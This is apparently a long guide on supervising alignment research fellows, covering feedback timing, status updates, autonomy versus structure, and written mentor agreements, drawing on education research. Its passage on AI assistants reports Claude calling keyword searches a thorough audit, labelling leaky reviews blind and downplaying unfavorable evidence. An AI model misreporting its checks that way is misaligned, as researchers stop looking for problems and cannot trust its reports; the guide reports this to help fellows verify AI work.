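The bigger difference is that homework problems hardly depend on each other, while research builds on earlier results. A late correction does harm mainly because the researcher has built more work on the mistake in the meantime. None of these experiments measured that harm. They also didn't study the timing of comments on dissertation chapters or paper drafts, so the advice about drafts rests on ordinary reasoning about deadlines. At most, the classroom research shows that a mentor needn't delay a correction for the sake of learning.

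It may still be worth letting someone finish a thought before giving feedback. *Supporting learning from text* (Swart, Nielen and Sikkema - de Jong, 2019) combined 104 comparisons of reading with and without feedback, covering 6,124 people. Feedback helped more when it came right after a text than when it interrupted the reading. Switching between the text and the feedback may make it harder to understand the text as a whole. However, the evidence on timing comes mostly from comparing different studies. The only experiment that compared the two timings directly had ten students in each group, and the interrupted students did better on one of its two tests.

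Delaying feedback may also help with difficult tasks. *The Impact of Prompts and Feedback*, a 2023 experiment on self-directed learning over several sessions, found that the group given prompts and delayed feedback did best in the second session. It cites an argument that harder tasks need more thought and that a delay leaves time for it. This supports having fellows write down their interpretation of a result before hearing their mentor's.

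### Time apart for exploring

A mentor's messages also bring ideas, and a constant supply of other people's ideas can be a problem. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested this with the traveling salesperson problem, which involves finding the shortest route that visits every city on a map and returns to the start. People worked in groups of three on maps of 25 cities, with 17 rounds per map and up to 50 seconds per round.

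The researchers randomly assigned people to groups that could see each other's latest routes in every round, in every third round starting with the fourth, or never. In a second set of trials, they added a feature that let people reload their own best route with one click.

| Contact within the group | Found the shortest route | Different routes tried | Found it when routes could be reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
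| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Groups in constant contact copied each other and settled too early. Groups without contact tried the most routes, but their average route was worse because nobody could help a member who was doing badly. Groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route significantly more often than groups in constant contact, and their average route was just as good. They did not find the shortest route significantly more often than groups without contact (48.3% versus 44.1%). The biggest improvements came in the rounds when people saw each other's work after a time apart. Even the person in the lead improved more in those rounds, apparently by borrowing pieces of routes that were worse overall.

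The reload button removed the advantage. People went back to their best route and adjusted it instead of trying something new. A fellow who starts every experiment by copying last week's script may be tempted to do the same.

After each round of the experiment, every participant saw the length of the route they had just submitted, including people who had no contact with anyone. The groups differed only in whether they saw other people's solutions. A fellow left alone with an open question has no such score and can spend the time getting more confident about a mistake, so the experiment doesn't support leaving fellows alone for days at a time.

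The participants were also peers, and three rounds lasted at most two and a half minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mentor should wait one day or five. Bernstein and colleagues don't expect the benefit in tasks that don't require exploration, which would include most debugging. The sensible approach is to correct errors quickly and save suggestions for scheduled meetings, particularly while the fellow is still looking for a question.

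### Updates, logs and slides

A short written update at the end of each working day is the easiest way to let a mentor see the work. The fellow commonly writes what they did and how it went, what they plan to do next, and what is slowing them down, then posts it in a chat channel that everyone on the project can read. On most days, the mentor can skim it in a minute without replying. The update is most useful when, for example, the fellow plans to train on the full dataset and the mentor knows that the dataset has a problem.

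The update has to make sense to someone who has forgotten the experiment. If it leaves out which model the fellow used or what the baseline was, the mentor has to ask and may not read the answer for another half day.

A research log is a running document in which the fellow records each experiment, with the plots, the settings and a few lines on what they learned. The MATS listings for summer 2026 include a stream on AI control (research on keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned) in which the mentor meets with the fellow for an hour each week to go through the log and give high-level guidance. The mentor also finds daily Slack updates very useful.

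Other mentors prefer slides for the weekly review. Preparing slides makes the fellow choose the results that bear on a decision, and a ranked list of proposed next steps on the last slide gives the mentor something specific to disagree with. But because the fellow chooses what to include, slides tend to omit failed runs and odd outputs that would make an experienced person suspicious. An appendix with sample prompts, training data and raw model responses helps, as does a log that the mentor can open.

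A log of mistakes is useful for avoiding repeated errors. One MATS fellow who finished in March 2026 regretted not keeping one, because they repeatedly made the same errors in setting up experiments and had to rerun otherwise sound work. Fast feedback had presumably helped them fix each error but hadn't stopped them from repeating it.

### Short status meetings

Some groups exchange this information in person. *Adapting Scrum to Managing a Research Group* (Hicks and Foster, 2010) describes SCORE, a system Hicks and Foster developed for their computer science students at the University of Maryland. They had been meeting each student once or twice a week for half an hour or an hour, which worked when each of them had two or three students, but not six or seven.

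A fixed meeting slot was too long for a student who only had progress to report and too short for one with a hard technical problem. Supervisors might also take a week to learn that a student was struggling, and another week to learn that the advice they gave hadn't worked.

So they separated progress reports from research discussions. Three times a week, the whole group met for 15 minutes, standing up. Each person, including the professors, took a minute or two to say what they had done since the last meeting, what had got in the way and what they would do next. Anything technical had to wait for a separate meeting, which they arranged when someone needed it. These meetings could last from 15 minutes to three hours. A senior student whose work was going well might go two weeks without one, and a student close to a paper deadline might have one every day.

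The short meetings work partly because advisers notice when a student goes quiet. Some students had avoided their adviser when they were embarrassed by a lack of progress, but under the new system Hicks and Foster could usually tell within a couple of status meetings that something was wrong. They decided against emailed reports because people easily ignore each other's emails and feel less accountable. The same objection applies to daily updates in a chat channel, at least if nobody responds to them.

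The evidence that SCORE works is encouraging but weak. After about a year and a half, Hicks and Foster surveyed the 13 students who regularly took part. Eight of them had also experienced the old system, and none rated SCORE worse on any question. On a five-point scale, the median improvement was 2.5 points for interactions with other students but only 0.5 for interactions with the adviser. The students were rating their own supervisors' idea, and they were comparing it from memory with a system that had already broken down. Several students also credited the group's weekly lunches, reading group and shared offices.

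The complaints are probably more informative than the ratings. Two junior students found the status meetings too short to learn what others were really doing, and a senior student suspected that beginners were getting less attention than he once did. Another student said that the pressure to report steady progress left no room to spend a day or two on a vague idea. Something similar happened to the groups in constant contact in the route experiment. Hicks and Foster told students that exploring was acceptable to report, but that student thought only senior people would dare to.

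SCORE also requires advisers to keep large blocks of time free for meetings at short notice, which many fellowship mentors can't do because they have full-time jobs elsewhere. Hicks and Foster often kept a weekly research meeting for outside collaborators who didn't attend the status meetings, and found that the two kinds of meeting worked well together. That combination suits a fellowship better than SCORE alone. Fellows can hold the status meetings without their mentors, as some projects in the largest MATS stream already do with daily standups.

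### How fast mentors reply

Alignment mentors who promise a response time usually promise one or two days. In the summer 2026 listings from MATS, the mentor of the AI control stream typically replies to questions within two days, and a stream that builds cybersecurity benchmarks promises a response within a day. A New York University team in the winter 2023–24 program said it typically replied within 48 hours. These are statements to applicants, so actual waits may be longer. One experienced mentor tells his collaborators that he may take one to seven days to answer a message. He tells them to book a call if they need him sooner, and says that people almost always book too few.

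Suppose a mentor takes two days to reply, and a fellow hits five problems in a row that each stop all work until the reply comes. The fellow would lose ten of the 60 working days in a 12-week program. So the mentor shouldn't be the first person a fellow asks about every problem. The waits below are judgments based on how far each delay would set a fellow back, since no experiment has compared them.

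| What the fellow needs | Whom to ask and how | Longest reasonable wait |
|---|---|---|
| A fix for a technical fault | Other fellows or an AI assistant, then a quick call | Same day |
| A check on a surprising result | The mentor, by message, with the plot and some raw outputs | One working day, and before building on the result |
| Comments on a draft | The mentor, in the document, by a date they set in advance | Two to five days |
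| A judgment about direction | The mentor, at the next scheduled meeting | A week |

Fellows can also shorten the wait for feedback. Busy mentors tend to answer messages in bursts, so a fellow who replies to a follow-up question within minutes may get a whole conversation, while one who replies three hours later may have to wait until the next day.

### A week built around Thursday

The MATS fellow who regretted not keeping a log of mistakes has described a team that held one review a week, on Thursday mornings. The fellow and a teammate had just under an hour with their mentors to present the past week's experiments on slides, discuss the results and plan the next week. A team lunch and other activities followed. The mentors had full-time jobs and were often unavailable on other days, except for periods when they answered messages.

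The fellow valued the precision of the feedback on Thursdays. But experiments often died there, and it was disheartening to learn that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. Some of the other fellows on the team said that Fridays felt like limbo, since everything else was a build-up to the next Thursday. (The team also spent about five of its twelve weeks looking for a project, so plenty of experiments were bound to die.)

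Faster feedback would not necessarily have saved that day. Two sentences posted the evening before might have been enough if the mentor could see the flaw in the plan, but if the flaw only became visible in the results, somebody had to run the experiment to find it. Waiting for approval also takes time.

A fellow can roughly estimate whether asking the mentor first would save time. Let *p* be the chance that the mentor would spot a fatal flaw in the plan, *d* the number of days the experiment takes, and *w* the number of working days the fellow would lose waiting for an answer. Asking first is worthwhile when *p* × *d* is greater than *w*. Suppose *p* is 30%, the mentor takes two days to reply, and the fellow can fill half of that time with other work, so *w* is one day. The expected loss from not asking is 0.3 days for a one-day experiment, so the fellow should just run it, but three days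 for a ten-day experiment, so the fellow should ask.

On this view, it's normal for a fellow who works quickly to lose a day occasionally. It's worse if the fellow runs a doomed experiment on Friday and spends Monday to Wednesday on variations of it. One midweek message from the mentor could prevent that. It also helps if the fellow keeps a second task ready, because they then lose very little time waiting for a reply and can ask questions more often.

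### Instant feedback from AI assistants

For many questions, a fellow no longer has to wait for the mentor. An AI assistant can find a bug from its error message and suggest a fix within minutes, at any hour. It can also immediately point out undefined terms and claims without a supporting figure in a draft, so the mentor can spend the next reading on whether the argument holds. The questions that still reach the mentor will therefore tend to be about results and direction.

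Judging results is riskier to delegate, as the same MATS fellow found while using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in early 2026. The fellow needed datasets of model responses that showed a particular trait. Claude would report that a dataset was good, but reading the responses by hand showed that many barely exhibited the trait or just talked about it. Sometimes Claude had searched for words associated with the trait instead of reading the responses, then described this as a thorough audit.

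Blind reviews failed in a similar way. The fellow asked Claude to have other AI agents compare two datasets and guess which behavior one of them contained, without telling them the answer. Claude frequently put the behavior's name in the file name and still reported the review as blind, even though it could explain well how blind reviews work. The fellow also saw it dismiss unfavorable evidence as noise and give trivial successes more prominence than real problems.

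This is one person's experience with models that are now most of a year old, and the fellow didn't try the same tasks with another company's model. Newer models may well do better. But a false report of a completed check can be worse than slow feedback, because a fellow who has read a confident audit stops looking for problems. A fellow still waiting for the mentor at least knows that nobody has checked the data.

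The fellow can test an audit with little effort by planting ten bad examples in the dataset and seeing whether the assistant finds them, or by reading 30 randomly chosen responses before accepting any summary. For a blind comparison, the fellow should personally name the files and check exactly what the reviewing agents received. A second model can help, but it may miss the same problems as the first.

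Using an AI assistant may also reduce exploration. A fellow who asks one for the next idea after every experiment is in something like constant contact, and several fellows who ask the same model may end up with similar ideas. This is only a guess, because nobody in the route experiment used an AI assistant, but writing down two or three ideas before asking takes ten minutes and avoids most of the risk.

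Mentors need to know whether a person or an AI did each check. In a daily update, "I read 50 responses and 6 were off-topic" and "Claude audited the dataset" can look equally reassuring, and a mentor who is skimming may not ask what the audit involved.

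## How much to direct and what to agree in writing

Two mentors can both meet their fellows every Monday and reply within a day, yet supervise in opposite ways. One arrives with a list of experiments for the week, while the other asks what the fellow plans to run and why. The usual way of describing this difference, as a scale from hands-on to hands-off, combines two things a mentor can adjust separately.

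### Structure and autonomy

A project's structure is its explicit goals, plans and checks, and the fellow's autonomy is how much they decide. A mentor who says "run these four experiments by Friday" provides a lot of structure and very little autonomy. One who says "look into shutdown resistance and tell me if you find anything" provides a lot of autonomy and very little structure. A mentor can provide plenty of both by asking for a two-week plan, with a prediction for each experiment and a date for giving up, and letting the fellow choose the experiments. Some fellows have neither, because their mentor rarely asks about progress but vetoes anything outside the mentor's own agenda.

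Gatfield and Alpert (2002) presented the best-known model of supervisory styles in *The supervisory management styles model*. They took 80 variables from 60 publications related to PhD completion, arranged them into a grid of four styles, and checked the grid in interviews with 12 supervisors. This model also has two dimensions, but according to SEDA, a British association for people who train university teachers, they are structure and support, not autonomy. A laissez-faire supervisor provides little structure or support. A pastoral supervisor gives a lot of personal support but leaves the student to manage the project. A directorial supervisor manages the project closely and avoids personal matters, and a contractual supervisor provides both structure and support.

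Support here means care for the student as a person. The grid leaves out who makes the decisions, which is what a mentor and fellow are most likely to argue about. A contractual supervisor could be kind and organized and still make every decision.

*Autonomous inventions, problem formulation, and inventive outcomes*, a paper on industrial research teams by Yang, Criscuolo and Sharapov, distinguishes operational autonomy (freedom over how to solve a given problem) from strategic autonomy (freedom over which problem to solve). A mentor who assigns the question but lets the fellow choose the method gives only operational autonomy, which is a sensible place for many beginners to start.

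Supervisors who direct people more don't seem to let them decide less. In *Facing the dropout crisis among PhD candidates*, Wollast, Aelenei and colleagues (2023) asked 925 candidates at two Belgian universities to rate their supervisors on structure, such as giving good advice on planning and carrying out research, and on autonomy, such as encouraging independent work. The two ratings had a weak positive correlation, 0.17 among men and 0.23 among women. Answers to the autonomy questions weren't very consistent with each other, which pulls correlations toward zero, but this wouldn't turn a strong negative correlation into a positive one.

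Wollast and colleagues also measured involvement (for example, whether the supervisor reassured the candidate when needed), which is close to what Gatfield and Alpert call support. The correlation between involvement and structure was much higher, at 0.56 for men and 0.66 for women. Purely pastoral and purely directorial supervisors are therefore probably rarer than a grid with four equal boxes suggests.

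Of the three, structure was most strongly linked to wanting to continue the PhD (0.39 for men and 0.35 for women, compared with 0.15 and 0.26 for autonomy). Wollast and colleagues conclude that structure matters most. That may be too strong, because the autonomy questions were noisier, which would make autonomy look less important than it is. Candidates also rated their supervisors 4.1 out of 5 on average for autonomy but only 3.6 for structure, so more of them had room to gain from structure. Candidates thinking of quitting may also rate their supervisors harshly on everything.

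Jang, Reeve and Deci, in *Engaging students in learning activities* (2010), avoided part of that last problem by sending trained observers into 133 American high-school classrooms. Teachers who provided more structure also tended to support autonomy more, and the researchers call the two complementary. Both predicted how engaged the students looked, but only autonomy support independently predicted how engaged they said they felt. High-school students have much less choice than research fellows, so this result is mainly useful as a check on the surveys of doctoral students.

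Wollast and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Overall, Deane and Peterson, which linked more support for autonomy from supervisors with more confidence in doing research. Confidence is worth having, but an overconfident beginner would also score well on a measure of confidence.

Structure and autonomy go together because regular check-ins limit how much time a fellow can lose on a bad idea. A fellow whose mentor will see the raw results on Thursday can try a doubtful idea on Monday and lose at most three days. If the mentor won't see anything until the end of the month, letting the fellow decide is much riskier, and a nervous mentor will start giving orders.

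### Matching direction to competence

In *Negotiating the Rackety Bridge*, Gurr (2001) says that a PhD should produce "competent autonomy" and that the supervisor's style should change as the student gets closer to it. Gurr turned this model into a tool for discussing whether the supervisor's style still matched the student's autonomy, and a group of PhD students used it about every six months for up to three years. The students reported that it encouraged them to think and talk about what they needed, but their feedback doesn't show that their research improved.

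Six months is twice the length of a typical fellowship. A mentor and fellow could have the same conversation in weeks three and eight.

*How to share the process of graduate advising* uses a more detailed scheme from management training, which recommends directing an enthusiastic beginner, coaching a disillusioned learner, supporting a capable but cautious performer and delegating to a self-reliant achiever. The scheme is useful because it sets the style separately for each task, rather than once for each person. A former software engineer may need no help with a training pipeline but a lot of help choosing a control condition. Supervisors can easily miss this, because someone who writes excellent code sounds just as confident when interpreting a graph.

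The disillusioned learner is also familiar: a fellow who, by week four, knows how to run experiments but whose first two ideas have failed. This fellow probably needs more direction for a while, along with some encouragement, though a mentor might step back because the fellow has learned the basics.

There is little evidence that supervisors should change their style by stage. Gatfield and Alpert called their model of change over time hypothetical, and Gatfield's *An Investigation into PhD Supervisory Management Styles* (2005) built on the same 60 publications and 80 variables. A York University guide for supervisors (2025) nevertheless credits the model with showing that students are most successful when supervisors adapt to each phase. The advice is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested it against keeping a constant style.

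How much to direct depends on the project as well as the person. Boehe (2014), in the theoretical paper *Supervisory styles*, argues that the right style depends partly on the research task. When a project's method and test of success are already specified, they supply much of the structure, so a mentor can leave the fellow alone fairly soon. An open empirical project lacks that structure, so the mentor and fellow have to add it themselves, for example by writing down predictions and limiting how long to pursue each guess.

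### Kind advisors and useful ones

Students who rate their advisor highly on one quality usually rate them highly on most others, which makes it hard to tell which qualities help. Debray, Dewald-Wang and Ennis (2024), in *Mentoring practices that predict doctoral student outcomes in a biological sciences cohort*, tried to separate empathy from useful feedback. They surveyed 129 doctoral students in four departments at the University of California, Berkeley, 24% of those enrolled. Seventy-nine students rated their advisor highly both for empathy and for meetings that helped them set and reach goals, and 20 rated neither highly. Only the remaining 30 rated one highly but not the other, so the two qualities could be distinguished only from their answers.

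Students with empathetic advisors felt more included and thought their labs handled conflict better. Those who got useful feedback felt better prepared for their careers and were more likely to find their research meaningful. When judging an advisor overall, students in the early and middle stages gave more weight to empathy, while those about to graduate gave more weight to feedback. Debray and colleagues suggest that late-stage students want criticism because they are making their work public. The shift could also be chance, since there were so few informative cases split across three stages. Students who received both empathy and useful feedback were the happiest and most productive, so a mentor has no reason to withhold criticism to be kind.

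The survey suggests more clearly that supervisors shouldn't leave it to students to ask for meetings. Students who had to arrange each meeting themselves saw their advisors less often than students with standing appointments or an open door. Women and non-binary students who met only as needed found their advisors less supportive and less clear about expectations than those with regular meetings did. First-generation students, parents and veterans also met their advisors less often than other students when they had to ask for meetings, but not when they had a standing appointment. Debray and colleagues think some students feel less entitled to ask.

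"Message me whenever you need me" works best for fellows who are already comfortable interrupting a busy expert, even though it sounds generous and respectful of any fellow's autonomy. A standing meeting doesn't reduce a fellow's autonomy, and it doesn't require the courage to interrupt.

### Who defines the problem

If making decisions turns someone into a better researcher, the benefit may take ten years to appear, so a satisfaction survey can't measure it. Sotaro Shibayama and his coworkers have followed Japanese life scientists long enough to check for it.

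Shibayama (2019), in *Sustainable development of science and scientists*, studied 162 professors and 791 of their PhD students. Students with more autonomy performed worse in the short term and better in the long term. The professor's lab therefore gets results more slowly, and the benefit comes after the student has left. Shibayama argues that this gives supervisors an incentive to allow less autonomy than would be good for their students.

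A fellowship makes this conflict sharper. The mentor may get a paper out of the twelve weeks, and the quickest way to get one is for the mentor to make all the important decisions. But the fellow can use what they learn throughout their career, mostly without the mentor.

*Early career training and development of academic independence* looks at which decisions matter. It covers 188 life scientists in Japan who earned PhDs between 1995 and 2011 and had their own students by 2018. They recalled how much responsibility they had as PhD students for choosing the subject, forming hypotheses, planning experiments, performing them and writing papers. Most had planned and run their own experiments, but fewer had the main responsibility for forming hypotheses (68%) or choosing the subject (46%).

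People who had carried major responsibility for the subject, the hypotheses and the writing were 37% more likely to have become associate professors, and 8% more likely to have become full professors, than people who had had none. Responsibility for planning and running experiments had no clear link with promotion, perhaps because so many people had it that few were left to compare them with.

The result may arise because supervisors let their best students decide more. It holds after controlling for how much people had published before starting the PhD, but a supervisor who has worked with someone for two years knows far more about them than can be learned from a publication list. The sample includes only people who stayed in academia and did well enough to supervise, and they may remember themselves as more independent than they were. Promotion also isn't a measure of good research.

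People who had worked on unconventional topics as students were 67% more likely to have published an unusually novel paper in the previous five years. These topics were new, used unorthodox methods or crossed disciplines. Responsibility for choosing the topic didn't predict novel work. So a mentor who assigns a strange problem may do more for a fellow's originality than one who offers a free choice among familiar ones. This fits the worry that fellowships steer newcomers into existing agendas, although here too, adventurous students may have sought out adventurous labs.

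Supervisors also tended to supervise the way they had been supervised. Those who were given major responsibility for their own subject as students were 27% more likely to give a student the same responsibility. A mentor who has never thought about how much to direct is quite possibly imitating their own advisor, who may have worked in a different field and had five years with each student.

### Lending research taste

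A mentor who has supervised about 50 junior researchers in interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) describes his main job as lending them his research taste while they build their own. Part of his reasoning is that running experiments takes all week, whereas an expert with years of practice needs only a few minutes to decide which of three directions looks best or to notice another explanation for a result. He can therefore supply much of the judgment a project needs in one 90-minute meeting a week with a pair of fellows, plus some messages.

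All of his recent fellows have published at a leading machine learning conference. But he picks about eight people from a group of 32 after watching them do a two-week research sprint, and all 32 have already completed a demanding application task. His fellows' success therefore doesn't show that 90 minutes a week is enough for everyone.

Fellows who rely on their mentor's research taste may never develop their own. If the mentor says "drop that and run this instead," the project improves, but the fellow mostly learns what that mentor thinks about that one experiment.

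Wang and Shibayama (2022), in *Mentorship and creativity*, come closest to providing evidence on how taste passes from one person to another. They measured how novel the publications of 143 Japanese professors were before each student arrived, then followed 685 of their PhD students. Having a more creative professor made no detectable difference to the novelty of students' work during the PhD. It made a difference later, once the students held faculty positions, but only for those who had had a lot of autonomy or had explored topics outside the professor's main expertise.

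One explanation is that people acquire judgment by using it near someone with more of it. Another is that creative professors give more freedom to students who are already inventive. Novel work also isn't necessarily good. The Shibayama studies come from one country and one broad field, and the two surveys of professors probably overlap, so the studies should count as fewer than three independent results.

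The easiest way to act on this is for the fellow to rank the possible next experiments before the meeting and write a sentence on what each will probably show. The mentor then gives their own ranking, with reasons. For example, the fellow might want to test whether contradictory instructions explain the shutdown resistance, while the mentor would first read 50 transcripts because the scoring might be wrong. The fellow can apply that reason to later experiments. The fellow will occasionally be right, so a list of disagreements and how they turned out gives both of them feedback on their research taste.

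Another experienced mentor, who supervises experiments on language models, has a good test of independence. He asks whether he would strongly endorse the decisions a researcher made between two weekly meetings if they hadn't spoken in that time. At the highest level, the researcher's proposals for the next week are better than his own, and he does little more than approve them. By his standards, a researcher who notices they are lost and quickly asks for help has also done well.

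He doesn't expect this of beginners. With people on a first project, he often sets the direction himself and judges them mainly on getting ideas to work. He thinks most people could reach a good or excellent standard on his criteria with 6 to 18 months of deliberate effort. That is longer than a fellowship, so a fellow who still needs help choosing a direction in week twelve hasn't failed.

One weakness of the test is that it measures agreement with the mentor. He partly guards against this by also looking for good ideas he hadn't thought of. Experimental results will eventually settle many disagreements, but a fellow doing conceptual work could pass every week by learning to predict the mentor's opinions.

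### Postdocs and experienced newcomers

Postdocs seem to welcome structure, though a supervisor may assume that someone with a PhD would find it insulting. The largest older survey, published in 2005 by the American scientific society Sigma Xi, collected answers from about 7,600 postdocs at 46 institutions in the United States. Those with the most structured oversight and formal training were more satisfied, rated their advisors higher, reported fewer conflicts and published more than those with the least. Postdocs who had drawn up a written plan with their advisor at the start also submitted more papers. Organized people are more likely both to write plans and to finish papers, so the plans may explain only part of the difference.

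Postdocs don't necessarily have much autonomy, either. Among the Japanese life scientists, the share with major responsibility for choosing the subject rose only from 46% in the PhD to 58% in the first postdoc, and the share with major responsibility for writing rose from 71% to 76%. All of these people went on to supervise students, so postdocs in general may have had less responsibility. Responsibility during the PhD predicted later promotion, but also knowing about responsibility during the postdoc didn't detectably improve the prediction. That may be because the people who had responsibility in the PhD tended to have it in the postdoc too, even after moving to a new lab. Hiroshima University's *So you’ve finished your PhD — now what?* (2026) describes research by Yusuke Sakurai that treats independence as something that keeps developing, unevenly, long after the degree.

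Alignment programs attract many experienced researchers who are new to the field, such as a physicist with ten papers who has never trained a language model. The physicist probably knows when an effect is too small to believe, but not which results in the field have failed to replicate. A reasonable approach is for the newcomer to write the plan and the mentor to look for flaws in it. This leaves most of the decisions to the newcomer, while the mentor supplies the knowledge of the field that the newcomer doesn't have yet.

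### Can mentors learn to do this?

Most supervisors have had no training. In a 2016 survey cited by Debray and colleagues, 69% of faculty said they had received none. Nearly half of the graduate students surveyed said they had frequently experienced poor mentoring, while faculty rarely thought they mentored poorly.

In 2014, Pfund and colleagues published a randomized trial of mentor training with 283 pairs of clinical research mentors and their mentees at 16 American academic health centers. They assigned about half of the mentors to an eight-hour course built around case discussions. The course covered six skills, including agreeing on expectations and fostering independence.

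The main outcome was the change in mentors' ratings of their own skills, and the trained mentors improved more. This is weak evidence, because mentors rarely notice when they are doing badly and these mentors knew whether they had taken the course. The mentees' answers are more convincing. Mentees of trained mentors reported larger improvements in their mentor's skills, looking back, and more changes in the mentor's behavior. The trial measured only ratings and reported behavior, so it doesn't show whether the mentees did better research or became more independent. But random assignment makes it stronger evidence of cause than any of the surveys, and a program could make time for eight hours of training.

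### What to put in a written agreement

Mentors and fellows often start with different expectations of supervision. *Sensemaking in supervisor-doctoral student relationships*, an interview study of nine doctoral students and their supervisors, found tensions between their assumptions about autonomy, competence and personal connection. Victoria University of Wellington's *Supervision meetings* tells students that difficulties often come from unclear expectations and advises a written agreement on meetings, preparation, written work, feedback, joint authorship and how to resolve problems.

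The table adds a few items that matter in alignment. The examples are suggestions for a twelve-week open empirical project.

| Item | What to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The question, why it matters for alignment, and what would count as success | Explain why one model resists shutdown in one test; a convincing negative result counts |
| Decisions | What the fellow decides alone and what needs a conversation | The fellow runs anything that takes up to three days; they change the main question together |
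| Meetings | Day, length, and what happens after a cancellation | Mondays, 45 minutes; a canceled meeting moves by no more than two days |
| Preparation | What each person does beforehand | The fellow posts results and ranked next steps on Sunday evening; the mentor reads them before the meeting |
| Messages | Where to ask, and how long a reply may take | Project channel, one working day for a surprising result; book a call if stuck |
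| Drafts | Dates, and what kind of comments the fellow wants | Outline in week 8, full draft in week 10, comments within three days |
| Checks | Which results a person must inspect, and what an AI may check alone | The fellow reads 30 random responses from every dataset and labels AI checks as such |
| Authorship | Who will be an author, in what order, and who may publish if they disagree | The fellow is first author; they revisit the list in week 9 |
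| Problems | Whom the fellow can tell if the mentor is the problem | A named program employee who doesn't report to the mentor |
| Review | When to change the agreement | Weeks 3 and 8 |

The line on decisions deserves the most time. Its three-day limit comes from the earlier rule for when to ask the mentor first. If the mentor finds a fatal flaw in 30% of plans and an answer takes one working day, asking becomes worthwhile once the planned work would take a little over three days. When the mentor finds one in only 10% of plans, the limit rises to ten days. The fellow therefore gains autonomy as their plans improve, and neither person has to guess when the fellow is ready for it. The same rule can let a strong coder choose implementations alone while still asking about controls.

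Authorship is much easier to discuss before there is a result. The mentor should raise it, because a fellow who will need a reference from them may not want to. The agreement should also name someone else the fellow can talk to, since only 61% of students in the Berkeley survey trusted their advisor to take criticism well.

An agreement made in a meeting doesn't help if the two people remember it differently. Victoria University of Wellington suggests that the student email a summary of the main points and decisions after each meeting, so the supervisor can correct any misunderstanding. For a fellow, four or five lines are enough, with decisions listed separately from ideas the mentor found interesting.

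The agreement doesn't need legal language. If it is longer than a page or takes more than an hour to write, the supervisor and researcher are probably trying to plan research they haven't done yet.

### Too much direction, or too little

Students complain more about too little supervision than about too much control. *What PhD students really want* (2010) surveyed astronomy students in Australia. Their average agreement was 2.3 out of 5 that supervisors spent too little time with them and 1.7 that supervisors restricted their research freedom, so most evidently disagreed with both complaints. The Belgian candidates likewise gave their supervisors lower marks for structure than for autonomy. But a student who has never chosen a research question may not realize how little freedom they have, and a mentor with a paper due in twelve weeks has more reason to take over than a professor with several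 years.

A fellow who gets too much direction asks permission for experiments that take an hour, never disagrees with the mentor, and can say what they are running but not what they would conclude from it. In meetings the mentor does most of the talking. To correct this, the mentor should hand over a whole class of decisions, such as every experiment below the agreed limit, and not intervene even when one looks mediocre. The mentor should also explain the purpose of a task and let the fellow choose the steps. A fellow who knows that an experiment is meant to rule out a scoring error can change it sensibly when something breaks.

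Excessive reporting needs a different remedy. One technical manager in London reportedly asked researchers to write down their goals every morning, report on them every evening and prepare slides for a weekly meeting. The team resented it, though they might have had plenty of freedom over the research itself. A mentor in this position should drop any report that doesn't change anything. The evening update usually makes the morning one unnecessary.

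With too little direction, a fellow may change the research question every week without a result that calls for it, or bring the same "next steps" to three meetings in a row. Some fellows polish a minor part of the project because it's the only part they're sure about. Others work hard for a month and are surprised when the mentor objects to the basic design.

When a fellow is drifting, it's usually better for the mentor to add structure before taking over. The fellow writes the question in one sentence, picks the experiment most likely to prove the current idea wrong, and shows the mentor the raw results by Wednesday. If that doesn't help within a week or two, the mentor can offer two questions and let the fellow choose. Assigning a question is still better than letting the fellow drift until the program ends.

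It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a stuck fellow needs more autonomy or more structure. The mentor can ask, "What would you do this week if I were away?" A fellow who has a good answer and was waiting for approval needs more autonomy, while one who has no answer needs more structure.

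## Dividing supervision among several people

A mentor with an hour a week can't debug code, track deadlines, read raw outputs, settle quarrels between teammates and also judge where the project is going, so some of this work will go undone unless other people do it.

### What a mentor can hand over

A mentor can easily hand over a job when the person taking it can tell whether they have done it well. For example, a fellow who fixes someone else's crashed training run can see whether it runs again. Checking a surprising result takes more knowledge, but a teammate can read the outputs and rerun the experiment, often more carefully than a mentor with ten minutes to spare. Former fellows can review plans, and ten of them graded the research plans that fellows wrote halfway through the winter 2023–24 MATS program.

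Deciding whether a project is still worth doing is much harder to delegate. More advisers may well improve the decision, but someone has to have seen enough of the evidence to make it and take responsibility for it. Writing the fellow's reference is also hard to delegate, because an employer wants to hear from someone who watched the fellow make decisions. A mentor who delegates so much that they see only polished summaries will have little to write.

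| Part of supervision | Who else can do it | What the main mentor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing technical faults | Other fellows, engineers, AI assistants | Usually nothing |
| Deadlines and accountability | Research manager | Saying which goals matter most |
| Reading raw outputs, rerunning experiments | Teammate or co-mentor | A look at the results behind the main claim |
| Specialist knowledge | Co-mentors, outside experts, other fellows | Deciding how far it should change the project |
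| Comments on plans and drafts | Co-mentors, former fellows | A final check of the argument |
| Personal problems, career advice | Research manager or other program staff | Noticing that something is wrong |
| Direction of the project | Anyone can advise | The decision |
| Reference | A co-mentor can write a second one | A first-hand account of the fellow's judgment |

### Supervising beginners as a group

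Some departments leave even the choice of topic to a group of supervisors, at least for a while. In *Should first-year doctoral students be supervised collectively or individually?*, Agné and Mörkenstam (2018) followed 145 students who entered the political science doctoral program at Stockholm University between 1991 and 2014. Until 2009, the department supervised each student individually from the start. From that autumn, first-year students instead met in groups of three to seven with two to four supervisors, and chose permanent supervisors later.

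Students who started in the group system and had finished by the end of 2016 took 57 months on average, compared with 92 months for those who had started with individual supervision. The real improvement may be smaller, because only eight students from the group system had finished, against 86 from the old one, and the slowest group students couldn't yet appear in the average. Someone admitted in the autumn of 2009 had little more than seven years to finish before the study ended, while a student admitted in 1995 could take 15 years and still be counted.

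Agné and Mörkenstam's other analysis is fairer because it includes students who were still working on their thesis. It uses Cox regression, which compares the chance of finishing in a given month among students who haven't finished yet. After adjusting for funding, membership of a research project, sex and year of admission, they report that students from the group system were 140% more likely to defend their thesis in any given month. They took this figure directly from a coefficient of 1.40. If that is an ordinary Cox coefficient, it means about four times the rate, so the size of the effect is unclear. They also estimate that the group system shortened the time to finish by 28 months, but this estimate includes only students who finished and doesn't adjust for year of admission.

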